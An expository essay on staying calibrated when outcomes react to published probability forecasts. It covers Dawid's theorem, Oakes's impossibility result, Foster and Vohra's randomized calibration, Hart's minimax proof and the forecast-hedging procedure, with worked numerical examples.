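# Calibrated forecasting when outcomes react to the forecasts

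## The forecasting task when outcomes react to the forecast

Calibration is a standard for judging probability forecasts. A forecaster who repeatedly announces probabilities of yes/no events is calibrated if the events to which she gives 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Statisticians developed the idea mainly for weather, which forecasts don't affect. Other outcomes depend on the forecast, because voters, investors, doctors or opponents hear it and then act. Probability theory, game theory and decision theory all bear on whether a forecaster can stay calibrated then.

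Sometimes a forecast brings about what it predicts. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a 62-year-old man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His physicians expect that he will never recover a tolerable life, the family agrees to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well be reasonable, but nobody can find out afterwards whether the prognosis was right. Withdrawal of treatment after a predicted poor outcome is the leading cause of death among patients in post-resuscitation care, according to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*. As *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out, a mistaken prognosis of this kind never produces an error signal, so the physician's record looks good whether the prognosis was right or wrong.

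An epidemic forecast can push the outcome away from what it predicted. A forecast of a high peak can persuade people to stay at home, which lowers the peak. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, added this reaction to a standard model of infection by letting the rate of contact between people fall as the forecast peak rose. When the simulated population reacted fast enough, the actual peak was about 12% lower than with no reaction. When the population reacted to current infections instead of the forecast, the reduction was about 8%. If people reacted quickly, a forecast that was too high could lower the peak more than an accurate one. Record and Pershing assumed that people cut their contacts in response, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but cannot measure its strength in a real epidemic.

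### One round, and the calibration error

The formal task is a game played in rounds. At the start of round $t$, both sides know all earlier forecasts and outcomes, $(p_1, y_1), \ldots, (p_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$. The forecaster chooses a probability $p_t$ between 0 and 1. The outcome $y_t$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

In this game, whatever produces the outcomes is a player called nature, and nature may try to make the forecaster fail. Most real publics don't try to do this, but assuming the worst is useful because a procedure that works against a determined opponent also works against an indifferent one, so the forecaster needs no theory of how people will react. In the version of the game in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026), the forecaster picks a finite list of permitted forecasts in advance, both sides may randomize, and the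 forecaster does not know the probability with which nature will choose 1.

To score a record of $T$ rounds, sort the rounds by the forecast. Let $n_T(p)$ be the number of rounds in which the forecast was $p$, and $\bar{y}_T(p)$ the fraction of those rounds in which the event happened. The calibration error is

$$K_T = \sum_p \frac{n_T(p)}{T}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_T(p) - p\bigr|,$$

where the sum runs over the values that the forecaster has actually used. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency, and a value used often weighs more than one used rarely. Some authors work with the cumulative error $T \cdot K_T$ instead. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, write it as $\sum_p |m_T(p) - p\,n_T(p)|$, where $m_T(p)$ is the number of times the event happened when the forecast was $p$. This form is easier for hand calculation: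 for each value, compare the number of events that occurred with the number that the forecasts implied.

Here is an invented record of ten days, with rain as the event.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast $p_t$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Outcome $y_t$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

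The forecaster said 0.7 on four days, which implies 2.8 rainy days. It rained on two of them, so the error is 0.8. She said 0.2 on another four days, which implies 0.8 rainy days. It rained on one of them, so the error is 0.2. She said 0.5 on the other two days, which implies one rainy day, and it rained on one, so the error is 0. The cumulative error is therefore 1.0, and dividing by the ten days gives $K_{10} = 0.1$.

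The forecasts of 0.7 were too high and those of 0.2 slightly too low, and these errors do not cancel in the formula. Her average forecast was 0.46 and it rained on 40% of the days, but this gap of 0.06 understates her errors at the individual forecast values. Ten days are also far too few to judge her calibration. Four days at 0.7 can give a frequency such as 0.5 or 0.75 but never 0.7, so even a perfect forecaster would show some error at that value.

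The formula also treats 0.70 and 0.71 as entirely separate forecasts. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists who test people's calibration usually avoid this by sorting forecasts into ten bins. Smooth calibration, which pools nearby values gradually, becomes important once the forecast is public. Other authors square the gaps before averaging them. This choice matters little for whether the error goes to zero, because the squared version always lies between $K_T^2$ and $K_T$, as Hart (2023) notes in *Calibrated Forecasts*. The squared version is 0.017 for the ten days above.

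A forecaster can have a small calibration error and still be poorly informed. The usual measure that also rewards information is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Foster and Hart (2023) describe a place where rain and sunshine alternate daily. One forecaster alternates between a 100% and a 0% chance of rain and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

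### What nature knows when it sets the outcome

The protocol leaves open how much nature knows about the forecaster when $y_t$ becomes fixed, and nearly every later result depends on this.

| Nature | What $y_t$ can depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Nothing the forecaster has done | Weather |
| Adaptive | All earlier forecasts and outcomes, but not $p_t$ | An opponent who moves at the same moment as the forecaster |
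| Forecast-aware | The earlier record and $p_t$ itself | A public that reads the forecast and then acts |

Dagan and colleagues allow an oblivious nature to follow any probability distribution over whole sequences of outcomes, as long as the forecasts don't influence which sequence occurs. An adaptive nature can learn and exploit the forecaster's habits. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes it as an adversary who sees everything the forecaster does except her randomization.

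If the forecaster follows a rule that assigns a single forecast to each history, and nature knows the rule, then nature can compute $p_t$ before it is announced, so an adaptive nature is equivalent to a forecast-aware one. Foster and Hart (2018) make this point in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, where they call a forecast "leaky" if nature knows its actual value before acting. If the forecaster instead draws $p_t$ at random, an adaptive nature knows only the probability of each possible forecast, while a forecast-aware nature sees the value drawn, so randomizing hides nothing from it.

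The physicians and the epidemic modellers face a forecast-aware nature, since the family and the public act after hearing the forecast. A player who forecasts an opponent's next move and keeps the forecast to herself faces an adaptive nature. If she published her forecast earlier, before the opponent moved, she could face a forecast-aware nature instead, which is harder.

### The response function

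In the simplest case, forecast-aware nature reacts the same way every time, and a response function $f(p)$ gives the probability of the event when the forecaster announces $p$. If she keeps announcing the same $p$, the event will happen in about a fraction $f(p)$ of those rounds, and the gap at that value settles at $|f(p) - p|$. The gap vanishes only if $f(p) = p$, which means that announcing $p$ makes the probability of the event equal to $p$. Such a forecast is called self-consistent, or a fixed point of $f$.

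In the sketch below, R marks points on a rising line, $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$, as when a prediction of death makes death more likely. F marks points on a falling line, $f(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p$, as when a prediction of overcrowded hospitals keeps people at home. Slashes mark the diagonal, where the probability of the event equals the forecast, and brackets mark where each line crosses it.

```
f(p)
1.0 |                                /
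0.9 |  F
0.8 |        F                 /
0.7 |              F                 R
0.6 |                   (F)    R
0.5 |                    R     F
0.4 |             (R)                F
0.3 |        R
0.2 |  R     /
0.1 |
0.0 |  /
      0.0   0.2   0.4   0.6   0.8   1.0   p
```

The self-consistent forecast is 0.4 on the rising line and 0.6 on the falling line. A forecaster on the falling line might reason that the event has a 90% chance if nobody hears a warning, and so announce 0.9. The public then reacts, and the event happens only 45% of the time. If she next announces 0.45, the public relaxes and the event happens 67.5% of the time. Each number was correct until she announced it and the public's behavior changed. If she announces 0.6, the event happens 60% of the time.

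Any response function without jumps has at least one self-consistent forecast, because it starts on or above the diagonal at $p = 0$ and ends on or below it at $p = 1$. A function with a jump may have none, while a rising function may have several, and some of these can lead to much better outcomes than others. The forecaster usually doesn't know $f$, so she can't find the self-consistent forecasts just by graphing it.

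The response function also assumes that each outcome depends only on the forecast for that case, which does not always hold. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) keeps this assumption but lets the response jump and differ from person to person according to features such as age or medical history. The assumption fits an example in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), in which students get extra help because someone predicted that they would not graduate. It fails for travel times, another example in the survey, because a driver's journey depends on what the system recommended to other drivers.

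### Dawid's theorem, and what it leaves open

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated. Such a forecaster has a single probability distribution over all possible sequences of events, and she computes each day's forecast from it, given everything she has seen so far. Suppose someone selects days for a test, using any information available before each day's outcome, including the forecast itself. If the selection goes on forever, then with probability one under her own distribution, the difference between the frequency of the event on the selected days and the average forecast on those days goes to zero. Selecting the days on which the forecast was close to 0.3 gives calibration at 0.3, and the same works for any other value.

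The proof uses the fact that, under the forecaster's own beliefs, each error $y_t - p_t$ has an expected value of zero given the past. The errors therefore behave like winnings in a fair game, where each may be large but their average over many rounds shrinks towards zero.

In the theorem, "with probability one" refers to the forecaster's own probability. The theorem shows that she must be certain of her future calibration, but anyone who doubts her beliefs can't rely on it to conclude that she will be calibrated. In a comment published with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane gave the example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent. But if the weather does the reverse, it never rains when she says 100% and always rains when she says 0%, so her calibration error is 1, the largest possible.

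A wrong belief is not always so easy to detect. Dawid discussed a forecaster who treats the days as independent, with a fixed but unknown chance of rain, and who announces $(r+1)/(n+2)$ after $r$ rainy days out of $n$. Her forecasts will be calibrated whenever the overall frequency of rain settles down, even if the days are not independent. If rain and sunshine alternate, she eventually announces about 50% every day and passes the basic test. But she fails a test restricted to days that follow a rainy one, because all of those days are sunny.

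The theorem covers events that react to the forecast, provided that the forecaster's beliefs include the reaction. Her probability for tomorrow then allows for the effect of announcing it, so the forecast she announces is self-consistent according to her beliefs. But if she is wrong about the response function, she is in the same position as Kadane's believer in odd-numbered days.

Dawid found the theorem troubling. People who make probability forecasts are often miscalibrated, and a sensible forecaster should admit that she might be too, but if she is coherent she must give this probability zero. She also cannot correct her forecasts when her record shows they are miscalibrated, because her initial distribution already determines how she must respond to every record. Dawid wondered whether some coherent distribution might be calibrated on every possible sequence, and thought it "doubtful,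 although not impossible".

### From Morgenstern to Foster and Vohra

Economists had worried about self-defeating predictions long before this. As Perdomo recounts, Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that self-consistent predictions exist, but did not work out how to find them efficiently. The work on sequential forecasting grew instead out of Dawid's question, which Oakes (1985) answered in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. He proved that no coherent distribution is calibrated on every sequence, because outcomes can always depend on the forecasts in a way that has no fixed point.

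Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra then showed, in a 1991 technical report, that a forecaster who randomizes can bring her calibration error as close to zero as she likes, whatever the sequence of outcomes. According to Hart, who contributed a simple proof in 1995, many editors rejected the paper without sending it to referees, saying that the result "cannot be true". *Biometrika* published it in June 1998 as *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998). Oakes's result makes the editors' disbelief understandable, but the two results do not conflict. In Oakes's setting, nature can work out each forecast from the forecaster's beliefs, but Foster and Vohra's forecaster draws hers at random, and nature must choose the outcome without knowing which value she drew.

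## Why no fixed forecasting rule can stay calibrated

No deterministic forecasting rule, that is, one that assigns a single forecast to each history, can be calibrated on every sequence. The simplest proof uses an example that Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give in a footnote, where nature makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_t < 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{if } p_t \ge 0.5. \end{cases}$$

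If the forecaster has used a value $p$ below 0.5, it rained on every day she announced it, so the gap between the frequency of rain on those days and the forecast is $1 - p$, which is more than 0.5. If $p$ is 0.5 or higher, it never rained on those days, so the gap is $p$, which is at least 0.5. The calibration error $K_T$ is a weighted average of these gaps, so $K_T \ge 0.5$ after every round. More data does not lower this bound, because the outcome is the same every time she announces a given value, so the errors for that value never cancel.

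The response function here equals 1 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0 for forecasts of 0.5 or more, so it jumps across the diagonal and no forecast is self-consistent. Outcomes can react this way even when nobody is trying to make the forecasts wrong. Suppose a hospital will be overcrowded unless it calls in extra staff, and it calls them in whenever the forecast chance of overcrowding is at least 50%. It will then be overcrowded exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

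### Two plausible rules

Suppose it rains only when the forecast is below 50%. A forecaster who always says 50% then never sees rain, so her calibration error is exactly 0.5 every day. The lower bound on calibration error therefore cannot be raised above 0.5.

Another forecaster says 50% on the first day and, on each later day, gives the fraction of past days on which it rained. Her first eight days go as follows.

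| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast $p_t$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Outcome $y_t$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four forecasts of 0.5 add 2 to the cumulative error, and the other four add 1, 0.67, 0.6 and 0.57. Her calibration error is therefore about 0.60, and it falls towards 0.5 as the pattern continues.

It is dry on every day she forecasts exactly 50% and rainy on every day she forecasts just below 50%. A summary of her record would still look excellent, because in the long run her average forecast approaches 50% and it rains on half the days. The rule $(r+1)/(n+2)$ from Dawid's example produces the same alternating weather against this nature. The rule passed the basic test on alternating weather only because that test pools all forecasts close to 50%. Pooling would not help the forecaster who always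 says 50%, since she never sees any rain.

### A sequence fixed in advance

A fixed rule can fail in this way even when outcomes don't react to the forecasts. Anyone who knows the forecaster's rule can work out her first forecast, write down the opposite outcome, feed that outcome into the rule to get her second forecast, and so on, producing the whole sequence of outcomes before the first day. If the weather happens to follow that sequence, her calibration error will be at least 0.5. Foster and Vohra state the impossibility in this form, with nature choosing the entire sequence at the start.

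The sequence on which a rule fails depends on the rule. The past-frequency rule fails on dry, rainy, dry, rainy, and so on, which a forecaster who expected alternation could predict perfectly. So far the argument shows only that each deterministic rule fails on some sequence.

Running a predictor and then doing the opposite is a form of diagonal argument, which logicians use to prove that no list or program can cover every case. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used such an argument against the idea of a universal learning machine. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses a generalized form of it to show that Ray Solomonoff's approach to universal prediction cannot meet two plausible requirements of computability.

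### Oakes's argument and Dawid's reply

Oakes used a random nature instead. He took a Bayesian forecaster and let it rain with probability $f(p)$ whenever her forecast was $p$, with an $f$ that has no fixed point. One such function is

$$f(p) = \begin{cases} p + \tfrac12 & \text{if } p \le \tfrac12,\\ 1 - p & \text{if } p > \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

So no forecast she keeps announcing can match how often it rains. For example, a forecast of 30% leads to rain 80% of the time, and a forecast of 70% leads to rain 30% of the time.

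This $f$ rules out perfect calibration, but a forecaster who always said 51% would see rain on 49% of days, so her calibration error would be only about 0.02. The 50% rule is more damaging because it rules out even approximate calibration.

The journal printed Oakes's article with comments by Dawid, who gave a different proof of the impossibility, and the statistician Mark Schervish, who showed that switching rules does not solve the problem. Schervish considered computable rules, which are those a computer program can carry out, and proved that there are uncountably many sequences on which none of them is calibrated. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability."

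This mattered to Dawid because he wanted to use calibration to define objective probabilities. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), he proved that any two sequences of forecasts that are both calibrated in his demanding sense must agree in the long run. He proposed treating the values they agree on as the correct probabilities, given the information used. But if no computable rule is calibrated on a sequence of outcomes, no program can supply such probabilities for it.

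Dawid replied that the sequences on which every computable rule fails must still be sparse, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives the set of these sequences probability zero. By his 1982 theorem, each such forecaster is certain that her own rule will be calibrated, so she is certain that at least one computable rule will succeed.

The 50% rule is technically difficult to apply to computable forecasts because a program may produce its forecast one digit at a time. If the digits begin 0.4999, an observer may never learn whether the number is below 0.5. V'yugin (2006), in *On impossibility of sequential algorithmic forecasting*, points out that no algorithm can decide this for every real number, so the test the forecaster fails may not be computable even if her forecasts are. He therefore used rational approximations to the forecasts and constructed a machine that combines coin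 tosses with an algorithm. With probability as close to one as desired, the machine produces a sequence on which every computable forecasting rule fails some computable test.

V'yugin's result is consistent with Dawid's reply, even though his machine is likely to produce the sequences that Dawid called sparse. If a program could compute the machine's own probability for each next outcome, a forecaster who used that program would be calibrated with probability one, by Dawid's theorem. That would contradict V'yugin's result, so no program can compute those probabilities, and the machine's output does not come from any distribution that a computable Bayesian could hold.

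### How common the bad sequences are

In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, the philosopher Belot proves that every forecasting rule, including every Bayesian one, fails even a very weak calibration test on "typical" sequences. The test splits the days into those with forecasts below 50% and those with forecasts of 50% or more. A forecaster passes if, in each group, the average of $y_t - p_t$ goes to zero or there are only finitely many days.

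"Typical" is used here in a technical sense from topology, which studies closeness without measuring distance or probability. Two weather sequences are close if they agree for a long time from the first day. A set of sequences is *nowhere dense* if every finite record can be extended so that no continuation of the extended record belongs to the set. For example, the sequences that never contain three rainy days in a row form a nowhere dense set, because adding three rainy days to any record excludes all its continuations from the set. A set is *meagre* if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A property is typical if the sequences without it form a meagre set.

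Belot's proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a weather record, each adding as many days as they like. A theorem about this game says that the sequences on which the forecaster passes form a meagre set if and only if the second player can always make the forecaster fail. On each turn, the second player follows the 50% rule and keeps adding days until the average error is at least 0.25 in size for either the low forecasts, where there is too much rain, or the high forecasts, where there is too little.

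The second player can always reach this point, however well the forecaster has done before. If the record is $n$ days long, adding $6n$ days is enough. At least $3n$ of these fall in the same group, and each has an error of at least 0.5 in the same direction. The old days in that group number at most $n$, and each can offset at most 0.5. The average error is therefore at least

$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 3n - 0.5 \cdot n}{3n + n} = 0.25.$$

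The first player can restore calibration on the next turn, but the second player will ruin it again. The average error in at least one of the two groups will therefore reach 0.25 infinitely often, so it cannot go to zero. There are only countably many computer programs, and a union of countably many meagre sets is meagre, so every computable rule fails to stay calibrated on a typical sequence.

But "typical" in this sense does not mean "likely". Suppose the same two players build a sequence of coin tosses, and the second always adds enough heads to raise the frequency of heads above 90%. This shows that the frequency of heads does not settle at 50% on a typical sequence, although with a fair coin it does with probability one. A forecaster who says 50% before each toss of a fair coin fails on typical sequences but will almost certainly be calibrated, so Belot's result gives her no reason to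 expect failure.

Dawid's reply has a weakness too, because it measures the bad sequences by the forecasters' own probabilities. Kadane's believer in rainy odd-numbered days also gives probability zero to the weather that proves him wrong. Belot grants that his result poses no special problem for a practical statistician. He objects to the view that rationality requires Bayesian beliefs, because that view would require people to be certain of success even when they know success is topologically rare. Belot makes a similar argument elsewhere about Bayesians who are certain they will converge to the truth.

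This dispute matters most when the outcomes don't depend on the forecasts. An opponent who wants the forecaster to fail can choose a bad sequence no matter how rare such sequences are.

### Randomizing when nature sees the draw

Suppose the forecaster chooses among several forecasts at random, and the outcome can depend on the value she draws. The 50% rule uses only that value, so it rains if she draws 0.4 and stays dry if she draws 0.6. The same proof works with the drawn values in place of the forecasts, so her calibration error is at least 0.5, whatever probabilities she used for the draw.

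Foster and Hart compare this to a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player can often protect herself by choosing at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, but not if her opponent sees her choice before moving. If the forecaster draws her forecast at random from values on both sides of 50%, nature cannot follow the 50% rule unless it sees the draw first.

### Forecasts of fixed precision

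Randomizing forecasts still leaves some calibration error if the forecaster announces probabilities only to a fixed precision. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, considers a forecaster who draws each forecast from a finite list whose values are at least $\Delta$ apart. Nature knows the probability of each forecast but not which one is drawn. Nature essentially makes the day dry if the forecast chance of rain is more likely than not to be above 50%, and makes it rain otherwise.

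To see why this works, add up the errors $y_t - p_t$ separately for forecasts up to 50% and for forecasts above 50%. Let $p^-$ be the highest permitted forecast up to 50% and $p^+$ the lowest one above it. On a rainy day, the forecaster draws a low forecast with probability at least one half, and its error is at least $1 - p^-$. She draws a high forecast with probability at most one half. That can add a lot to the high total only if its error is large, but the error of a high forecast is at most $1 - p^+$. The expected change in the low total therefore exceeds the expected change in the high total by at least

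$$\tfrac12(1 - p^-) - \tfrac12(1 - p^+) = \tfrac12(p^+ - p^-) \ge \tfrac{\Delta}{2}.$$

The same holds on dry days, when the high total falls by more than the low total. After $T$ rounds the two totals differ by at least about $\Delta T/2$, so at least one of them has an absolute value of at least about $\Delta T/4$. Dividing by $T$ gives V'yugin's lower bound of $0.25\Delta$.

For example, suppose the permitted forecasts are 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, so that $\Delta = 0.1$. The forecaster draws 0.45 or 0.55 with nearly equal probability, making 0.55 slightly more likely on alternate days. Rainy and dry days then alternate, and it rains on about half the days with each forecast. Both forecasts are off by about 0.05, so her calibration error is about 0.05. Each forecast contributes about half of this error, or 0.025, which equals V'yugin's bound.

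Some error is unsurprising here, since the true chance of rain may lie between two permitted values. But V'yugin's result also covers a forecaster who changes the permitted values from day to day, as long as the spacing between them never falls below $\Delta$.

*On Calibration Error of Randomized Forecasting Algorithms* (V'yugin, 2007) describes a method by Sham Kakade and Dean Foster that computes an exact forecast and then randomly rounds it to precision $\Delta$. With probability one, the total error of the forecasts in any chosen interval, divided by the number of rounds, is eventually no larger than $\Delta$. V'yugin shows that no forecaster who rounds in this way can guarantee an error much smaller than that. This lower bound is consistent with the positive results, because they guarantee only a small error at a fixed precision. Foster and Vohra's forecaster can still make her error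 as small as she likes by choosing a fine enough list of forecasts at the start.

She must keep refining the list to bring the error to zero. Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer proved that a randomizing forecaster can pass any countable set of well-behaved statistical tests. Each test is a gambler who bets against her forecasts and must never go into debt, and she passes if the gambler does not become infinitely rich. V'yugin shows that this guarantee requires ever more precise forecasts. At any fixed precision, nature can follow the rule above, and a gambler can grow rich without limit by staking a small fraction of his money on rain when the forecast is low and against rain when it is high.

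## Staying calibrated by randomizing

Foster and Vohra's theorem, that a randomizing forecaster can make her calibration error as small as she likes, requires nature to set each outcome without seeing the draw. They state it for a nature that picks the whole sequence at the start, and later proofs cover an adaptive nature as well. In the form that Foster and Hart give it, there is for every $\varepsilon > 0$ a randomized procedure with

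$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \sup_{\text{nature}}\ \mathbb{E}[K_T] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random draws and the supremum covers everything that nature might do. The bound holds against all natures at once, so she can say in advance how long a record she needs, whatever the weather turns out to be. Foster and Hart also show that the error becomes this small with probability one and not just on average.

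The outcome may depend on the forecaster's procedure as well as the past record. If the forecaster tosses a fair coin and announces 40% on heads and 50% on tails, the outcome may depend on that rule but not on how the coin landed.

Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, treat randomization as a way of hiding the forecast until the outcome is known. A forecaster who predicts an opponent's move can keep the forecast in a sealed envelope. A weather forecaster can publish immediately, because the weather won't react to the randomly drawn forecast. But the calibration guarantee no longer holds if the public reads the drawn forecast and acts on it, as the 50% rule shows.

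### Hart's minimax proof

Hart turns the task into a finite game. The forecaster may use only the $N$ values $\frac{1}{2N}, \frac{3}{2N}, \ldots, \frac{2N-1}{2N}$, and play stops after $T$ rounds. With $N = 10$, the permitted forecasts are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The forecaster tries to minimize $K_T$, and Nature tries to maximize it. A strategy for either player specifies what to do after every possible history and may include random choices.

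Suppose for the moment that the forecaster knows nature's strategy. After each history she then knows the probability $q_t$ that nature will choose 1 next, and she can announce the permitted value closest to it. She will still make some error, from both rounding and luck.

Rounding moves each forecast by at most $\frac{1}{2N}$, so it adds at most $\frac{1}{2N}$ to the calibration error.

Luck matters because the event will not happen in exactly the expected number of rounds. The differences $y_t - q_t$ behave like winnings in a fair game, as in Dawid's theorem, and each has a variance of at most $\frac14$. Over $n$ rounds with the same forecast, their sum is therefore at most about $\frac12\sqrt{n}$ in size on average. Adding this up over the $N$ forecast values gives the largest total when she uses all of them equally often, $T/N$ times each, and that total is $N \cdot \frac12\sqrt{T/N}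 = \frac12\sqrt{NT}$. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[K_T] \le \frac{1}{2N} + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}},$$

which is at most $\frac1N$ once $T \ge N^3$.

With $N = 10$, 1,000 days are therefore enough for an expected error of at most 10 percentage points. If she uses each forecast on 100 days, the number of rainy days among them typically misses its expected value by up to 5, or 5 percentage points, and rounding adds up to 5 more. Hart lowers the 1,000 days to 760 with a tighter calculation, which uses the fact that luck matters less when the chance of rain is far from 50%. The $N^3$ growth in the number of days can't be improved while she works by rounding. If the chance of rain varies evenly between 0 and 1, she uses each forecast about $T/N$ times in $T$ days, and reducing the error from luck to $1/N$ requires about $N^2$ uses.

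A forecaster who knows the true chances should be calibrated, so none of this is surprising yet. But she has a different good strategy for each nature, and she needs a single one that works against all of them. Having a good strategy for each nature doesn't generally mean that such a single strategy exists. Hart compares this to the fact that every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children.

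John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 allows this step in games where each player has finitely many plans and may randomize among them. If a player can keep the expected payoff at or below some level against any strategy she knows beforehand, then she has a single strategy that keeps it there against all of them. The theorem needs both randomization and a finite number of plans. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins show the same side, she can always win if she knows the other coin, but any fixed choice can lose if she doesn't. If two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins, there are infinitely many plans, and neither player has a safe strategy even with randomization. Hart restricts the forecaster to a finite list of forecasts and a fixed number of rounds so that the theorem applies.

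Applying the theorem to the calibration error gives her one randomized strategy whose expected error is at most $1/N$ after $N^3$ rounds, whatever strategy nature uses. She has to randomize only because she no longer knows nature's strategy when she chooses her own.

The proof also depends on nature not seeing today's forecast. If nature could react to it, the forecaster would have no probability $q_t$ to round before she announced her forecast. Against the 50% rule, for example, even knowing nature's full strategy doesn't help her.

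Hart's proof shows that a calibrated strategy exists but, as he points out, does not construct one. The game is finite, so a computer could in principle find the strategy, but the search is too large to be practical. With 10 permitted forecasts and 1,000 days, a plan that reacts only to the weather has to cover about $10^{301}$ possible weather records. The calibration error depends only on how often the forecaster used each forecast and how often it then rained. The computer could therefore work backwards from the last day through all possible tables of these counts, but there are still about $10^{40}$ possible tables at the end of that day.

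### Forecast hedging

Foster and Hart found a procedure a person could carry out with pencil and paper. The permitted forecasts are $0, \frac1N, \frac2N, \ldots, 1$. For each forecast $p$, the forecaster tracks the past error $e(p)$, which is the frequency of rain on days she announced $p$, minus $p$. A value she has never used has an error of zero. Each day she does the following.

1. If some permitted forecast has a past error of exactly zero, she announces it.
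2. Otherwise she goes up the list until she finds the first forecast with a negative error. The one just below it has a positive error. She draws one of these two neighbors at random, with probabilities that make the expected past error zero.

If the lower neighbor has error $e_1 > 0$ and the upper one has error $e_2 < 0$, she announces the lower one with probability $|e_2|/(|e_1| + |e_2|)$. Step 2 always works because rain can't be less frequent than a forecast of 0 or more frequent than a forecast of 1. If neither of those two forecasts has zero error, the error is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must change sign somewhere between them.

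Here is an invented record of 34 days with $N = 4$.

| Forecast | Days used | Rainy days | Frequency | Past error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.10 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Each row has one more or one fewer rainy day than the forecasts implied, so the cumulative error is 5 and $K_{34}$ is about 0.147. The past error changes sign between 0.25 and 0.5. The forecaster therefore announces 0.25 with probability $0.10/0.225 = 0.444$ and 0.5 with probability 0.556, so that the expected past error is $0.444 \times 0.125 - 0.556 \times 0.10 = 0$.

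It has rained on more than a quarter of the days when she forecast 0.25, and on fewer than half of the days when she forecast 0.5. Rain today will therefore worsen her calibration record if she has drawn 0.25 and improve it if she has drawn 0.5, while a dry day will do the opposite. The cumulative error after day 35 is as follows.

| Forecast drawn | Probability | If it rains | If it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|
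| 0.25 | 0.444 | 5.75 | 4.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.556 | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| Expected value | | 5.06 | 5.17 |

Dividing by 35 gives an expected calibration error of 0.144 if it rains and 0.148 if it is dry, compared with 0.147 the day before. Randomizing doesn't reduce the error every day, but neither rain nor dry weather can raise it much. If nature could see the draw, it would send rain after a forecast of 0.25 and dry weather after 0.5, and the cumulative error would rise by 0.75 or 0.5 every time.

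The proof that this works in the long run follows the squared errors,

$$X_T = \sum_p n_T(p)\, e_T(p)^2,$$

because $X_T/T$ is never smaller than $K_T^2$. Write $e$ for the past error at the value $p_t$ that she draws. When the outcome arrives, the total changes by

$$X_t - X_{t-1} = 2e\,(y_t - p_t) - e^2 + \frac{\bigl(e - (y_t - p_t)\bigr)^2}{n_t(p_t)}.$$

The last term shrinks as she uses the same forecast more often. Its sum over $T$ rounds grows only about as fast as the logarithm of $T$, so its average per round approaches zero as $T$ grows.

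In the first term, let $m$ be the midpoint between the two neighbors and split $y_t - p_t$ into $(y_t - m) + (m - p_t)$. The part with $y_t - m$ has an expected value of zero, because the expected past error is zero and nature chose $y_t$ without knowing the draw. The other part is small because $p_t$ is only $\frac{1}{2N}$ away from $m$. On average, then, the first term is at most the expected value of $\frac1N|e|$. Since $\frac1N|e|$ is never more than $\frac{1}{4N^2} + e^2$, and the formula subtracts $e^2$ again, the first two terms together add at most $\frac{1}{4N^2}$ per round. (If she announced a value with an error of zero, both terms are zero.)

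So the expected value of $X_T/T$ is at most $\frac{1}{4N^2}$ in the long run, and taking the square root gives a calibration error of at most $\frac{1}{2N}$. In the example, the first two terms add 0.0153 on day 35 whether it rains or not, just under the limit of $1/64 = 0.0156$. The last term is still larger than this if it rains, because 34 days is a short record.

The guaranteed error for $N = 4$ is therefore 12.5%. No procedure restricted to these five forecasts can guarantee less, because if it rains each day with a chance of 12.5%, independently of everything else, the closest permitted forecasts, 0 and 0.25, are both off by 12.5 percentage points. With $N = 50$ the guaranteed error is 1%.

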